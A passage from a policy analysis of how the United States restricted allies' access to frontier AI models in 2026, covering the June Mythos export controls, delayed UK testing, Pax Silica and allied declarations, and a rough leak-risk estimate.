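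The rule also lists excluded technologies. When the U.S. Department of State compared licence requests with the list, about 18 per cent were ineligible for the exemption. Companies can still apply for a licence for those items, and the department took 16.6 days on average to process such requests. One company complained that an entry covering submarine technology would disrupt AUKUS. The department kept the entry so that it could continue reviewing those transfers to protect critical technologies.

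The partners have eased the rules further since then. In its defence act for 2026, Congress removed a requirement to notify it of exports under the exemption. American and Australian officials exchanged letters in February 2026 confirming that they wanted companies to use the exemptions as much as possible, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). In October the State Department proposed narrower controls on parts for military submersibles, according to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026). But the proposal would also expressly list some parts for naval nuclear propulsion as significant military equipment. Companies have until 30 November to comment.

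AUKUS has therefore become more open but kept its internal limits. It is too early to tell whether the arrangement is secure. The changes deal mainly with who may receive technology, and common export laws would not have stopped the intruder who broke into the Australian subcontractor. One company asked for common cybersecurity standards, but the State Department considered the request outside the scope of the rule.

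Canada belongs to the Five Eyes but is outside the AUKUS exemption, and has an older exemption of its own. In 1999, after what the State Department described as unauthorised exports and re-exports of American defence goods, the United States removed several types of equipment from that older exemption. Canada agreed to improve its controls, and in 2001 the United States expanded the exemption again. The temporary restriction worked because Canada knew what it had to fix and could do so without giving up anything it badly wanted.

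### What the cases have in common

Both older projects leaked through the United States as well as through its partners. Keeping the partners out would have stopped some leaks, including probably the most damaging one from Los Alamos, but American security would still have been inadequate. The United States had less control over its partners' security than over its own. Groves had to accept Britain's vetting, and the Pentagon had little ability to supervise passwords at a 50-person company in Australia.

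Limits on sharing worked better for equipment and software than for knowledge. The United States withheld the F-35's source code from its partners and kept the aircraft built for Turkey, but it couldn't take back what British physicists had learned at Los Alamos. Similarly, an AI alliance could restrict access to model weights more easily than it could contain training methods its members had already learned.

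How countries responded to exclusion depended on what they could do about it. Britain built the weapon on its own. Turkey kept its Russian missiles, continued developing its own fighter and sought readmission. Canada improved its export controls. France, which lost a large submarine contract with Australia because of AUKUS, recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra, but sent them back within weeks. A country seems more likely to meet American conditions if they are clear and undemanding, and more likely to develop its own alternative if it has the means and sees no route to readmission.

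These three projects cannot provide a leak rate for the earlier calculations. They are famous cases, chosen because they bear on the AI proposals, and they differ in size, duration and kind of secret. The selection also leaves out long-running projects that may have leaked less, such as Britain's use of American Polaris and Trident missiles on its submarines since the 1960s.

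## What happened when Washington restricted its allies' access in 2026

The United States restricted its allies' use of American AI in 2026 much less severely than it had restricted nuclear cooperation after the Second World War, when it withheld its atomic weapons research from Britain for 12 years. The strictest of the 2026 restrictions lasted 18 days and stopped foreigners from using finished models. Using those models would have taught them little about how to build one. No report suggests that an allied government held the models' weights. The year's events therefore provide evidence about withholding hosted access but almost none about withholding weights.

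### The April objection

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in early April 2026, let about 50 organisations test it on their own systems, and then planned to add about 70 more. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House opposed the expansion because officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency was already using it.

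Neither reason was specific to allies. The shortage of computing power mattered because the government wanted to be served before other customers, not because of leaks.

There was some evidence for the worry about misuse. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. The details remain unclear, but The Next Web describes unauthorised use of a hosted model and doesn't report that anyone took the weights. A longer list of users gives outsiders more logins to steal, but this group got in when the list was at its shortest, so even a short list needs good controls.

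Despite the objection, Anthropic had by mid-June given Mythos to organisations in "more than 15 countries" so that they could scan their systems for flaws, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The recipients included healthcare, communications, power and water organisations. The European Union was still asking for access to study what the model might do.

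### The June ban

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei in a letter that two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards, because Anthropic meant it for general use. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, so the same restriction applied to British and Chinese officials.

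The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company cut off every customer, including Americans. Anthropic evidently couldn't sort its users by nationality overnight. An alliance that wants to offer different levels of hosted access would have to build a way to sort users before an emergency.

An administration official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards. The government had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

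The reported trigger was a jailbreak, not theft or a leak by an ally. A ban on foreigners is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same trick and a foreign one could borrow an American's account. The complete shutdown stopped both, but it took the models away from everyone. The shutdown benefited American agencies by giving them some time to repair their systems before more people could attack them with Mythos. But allies' hospitals and water companies needed the same repairs and couldn't use the newest model to find flaws in their systems.

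Americans also got access back first. In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Allies waited until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. None of these conditions required an ally to improve its security, which is further evidence that the allies' security was not the problem.

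The order may also have had political causes. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request that month, so the dispute with Anthropic can't fully explain the order.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI. Forethought wanted all the founding members to share the kill switches in its proposal, but in June 2026 only Washington had one.

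### The G7 talks on "trusted partners"

Three days after Lutnick's letter, G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian. Three diplomats told Reuters the leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Representatives of several countries raised the idea, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the president's team had an open line of communication with its allies.

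This would have been graded membership, which governments were trying to negotiate after losing access. The published accounts don't include the security requirements a partner would have had to meet. Two weeks later the controls ended for every country at once, which removed the immediate need for a list. But Lutnick could still impose them again, and the allies had no published rule for who would keep access next time.

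### British testers have to wait

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

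Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American testing was complete. According to Mint's summary of the report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

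De Zoete's letter seems to conflict with that claim, because it says the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if American testers had already finished with Astra. The request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban, and neither report suggests that the institute had ever leaked anything.

A delay has some security value because fewer people can use an unreleased model in its first weeks. But a second group of experienced testers then starts late and has less time to find a danger the Americans have missed. If the testers start after the release, British companies get their warning too late to prepare.

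This episode is more worrying than the June ban because the White House was asking companies to make Britain wait, and Britain was the only ally in the core of Zelikow and colleagues' smallest circle. If the top grade doesn't guarantee early access, other countries have less reason to accept a low grade or to spend money on earning a higher one.

### Pax Silica

While Washington was restricting access to models, it was also recruiting countries for a coalition to secure AI supply chains. The State Department launched the coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA. About two dozen countries have since joined. Pax Silica offers members joint investments and encourages common export controls, but it doesn't promise them access to any model.

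The European Commission joined Pax Silica on 25 June, 13 days after Lutnick's letter and while the ban was still in force. CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains* reports that the Netherlands had joined earlier that week. In April, the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* noted that the EU wasn't taking part. The ban didn't stop Europe from cooperating with the United States on chips and minerals, perhaps because European governments had already decided to, or because they needed secure supplies whatever happened to Fable.

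Also in June, 35 countries signed an American declaration on "AI Opportunity". When Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, announced the number, he called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The commitment was largely symbolic, with signatories agreeing on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

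Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined Pax Silica in June and has since joined the rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese President Xi Jinping launched in July. Reuters knew of no other country in both. Reuters also obtained a draft American letter, described in The Jerusalem Post, that tells the 35 signatories to "choose deliberately" and says they cannot combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. Reuters couldn't establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

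Kazakhstan's double membership is currently a small leak risk. Pax Silica gives Kazakhstan no weights or training methods to pass to China, although members could learn about each other's weak points if they began sharing supply chain details. The letter's terms are also unequal, because a country that gave up its Chinese option would still have no assurance that Washington wouldn't cut off its access to American models again.

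#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Officials now often call AI "super intelligence", and according to a footnote, the two terms mean the same thing to some participants.

The full text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories say they will work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. The sensitive technology includes software and knowledge "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic leverage over the participants.

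That wording seems broad enough to cover model weights and algorithmic secrets, though it mentions neither. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of technological knowledge as a central aim. But the declaration includes no required security level, inspections or penalties for careless members. It proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience that might write such rules. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that the declaration isn't binding and assigns no money.

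Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate. Anews reported that Helberg told the *Financial Times* he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The Commission hadn't signed by 16 November, and there seems to be no public report that any of the four has signed since.

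Hereditary rulers govern Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Kazakhstan is also authoritarian. Pax Silica therefore differs from the coalition Amodei proposes, whose members would have to renounce AI-powered repression. The two Gulf states bring capital and energy, and they might well guard a data centre effectively. But admitting them weakens the claim that the coalition is legitimate because its members answer to voters. Both states also want some independence from Washington. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that his country seeks "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, and that it was too early to tell how decisions like the June ban would affect American aims.

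Five of the nine countries Forethought proposed as founders of a joint AGI project signed in San Francisco: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands did not. The Dutch absence is particularly important because of ASML, although the Netherlands belongs to the wider Pax Silica.

Washington was also negotiating with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI, VOA reports. Such an exchange could make both countries safer and needn't involve access to any model. But allies whose testers have had to wait for access will want early warnings at least as good as those China gets.

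### What the allies said

Several moves towards "sovereign AI" (AI that a country controls itself) came before the June ban, so they were not responses to it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, published in February, proposed that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the costs of developing frontier AI. It warned that a country depending on the United States or China for access could face coercion. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* dates the EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, to 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter.

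The best-developed plan predates the ban. In a 2025 blueprint from Oxford, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that countries other than the United States and China build advanced AI together. The ban was a vivid example of the danger they had described, but no government has announced that it will carry out the plan.

Allied governments made several agreements with one another in the autumn. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership they began in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits their institutes to share information about frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. According to the statement printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, they will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, which is a sensible way to pass on warnings without creating a new network to protect.

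The statement doesn't mention the September request. The partnership could help the two institutes share work and compare results, but it can't give them a model that an American company has withheld from both.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada. Neither the United States nor China signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign either. Britain and Japan are the only governments that signed both this declaration and the one in San Francisco.

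According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for testing frontier models, strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, and publish non-sensitive test findings. Developers promise to support independent testing where appropriate and to have ways of shutting down models they control. Several of these measures could give an ally useful warnings without giving it access to model weights.

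But developers will support testing only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so the declaration would not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from following the White House's request. The planned public repository could also hold testing protocols and stress-test results, including detailed methods that Thurnherr would share only case by case. The signatories will have to decide what counts as sensitive before they add material to it.

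Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI and testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the British-Canadian partnership and the Paris Declaration all lack a plan for a joint frontier model. The three agreements would help allies understand and withstand American models, but not replace them.

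### What the allies have paid for

In October, the British government promised hundreds of millions of pounds for AI, including new investment in chip design in Edinburgh and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, and quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

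The programmes should make Britain safer and perhaps a little less dependent, but they are far too small to build a rival to the best American models. American companies expected to spend $300 billion or more on AI infrastructure in 2025, several hundred times the likely size of the British package. The government had only announced the money, and some of it will take years to spend.

The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, but EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the EU does not expect to choose the consortia that will build them until early 2027. The consortia would therefore have to build very quickly to finish the five that Abecassis and colleagues expected by 2027.

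In early December, French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten brought together Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in Paris. The eight companies agreed to work together to "win the AI race", as Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) puts it. Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* reports a French estimate that their projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy between 2030 and 2035, though no one has agreed to invest that sum.

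Macron also said that France had reserved 25 gigawatts for data centres, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. If Belfield is right that a frontier cluster could need five gigawatts in 2030, the reserved power would supply five such clusters, and the installed capacity would supply less than a fifth of one. The reservations matter because developers can't build without power, but they are still mostly plans.

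ASML's participation could become important because it gives European governments another reason to consider what they could demand in return for the company's chip-making machines. So far, the meeting has produced a promise of industrial cooperation but no threat to withhold anything from American customers.

### Could exclusion create new targets?

If excluded allies build their own frontier models, China will have more places to steal from, just as Britain's separate bomb project gave Soviet intelligence a second target. Using the leak rates assumed earlier, we can calculate how likely an allied project has to be before exclusion increases the overall risk.

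Suppose an ally's own frontier project would average 0.3 leaks a year, the middle rate assumed for the American one. Giving the ally a full copy of the American weights would add 0.05 leaks a year, and giving it hosted access would add 0.005. If the ally would build its own project only when refused access, refusing hosted access increases the total risk if the chance that it would then build one is above about 1.7 per cent (0.005 ÷ 0.3). For a full copy of the weights, the threshold is about 17 per cent.

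These rates are invented, and the calculation makes two generous assumptions in favour of sharing. It assumes that access would stop the ally from building its own model, but many governments want their own AI for jobs and prestige as well as security, and might continue anyway. It also assumes that the ally's model would be as valuable to a thief as the American one, but if it was a year behind, a Chinese laboratory would probably have something better already. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 17 per cent is a good reason to treat logins and weights differently. A modest chance that refusing access would provoke a rival project can justify the small risk of hosted access, but the chance would have to be much larger to justify handing over weights.

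Europe's limited computing power reduces the risk of leaked model weights, but perhaps not of leaked methods. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that middle powers look for alternatives to the current way of developing AI, which might be cheaper. If they found one, a Chinese laboratory short of chips would want to steal it, even if the model they had trained with it was mediocre.

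The proposed club would also face the risk of leaks, which makes some Americans want a small coalition. Its 33 member governments, the 27 in the EU and six others, would have to agree on who could see its research. Its founders could keep the work in a few well-guarded laboratories, but then most members would again depend on someone else.

Allies that lose confidence in American models can turn to Chinese ones instead of building their own. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that after the June decision much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". A hospital in an allied country can run such a model on its own machines, where Washington can't switch it off. This gives China no new secrets to steal, since the weights are already public. But American companies lose customers, and Washington has less leverage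 when it asks governments to choose between the two coalitions.

By early December 2026, no ally was publicly known to have started a frontier project because of the year's restrictions. Six months is too short to be confident that none will follow. Britain kept its decision to build an atomic bomb secret from the public for more than a year, and took almost six years to test one.
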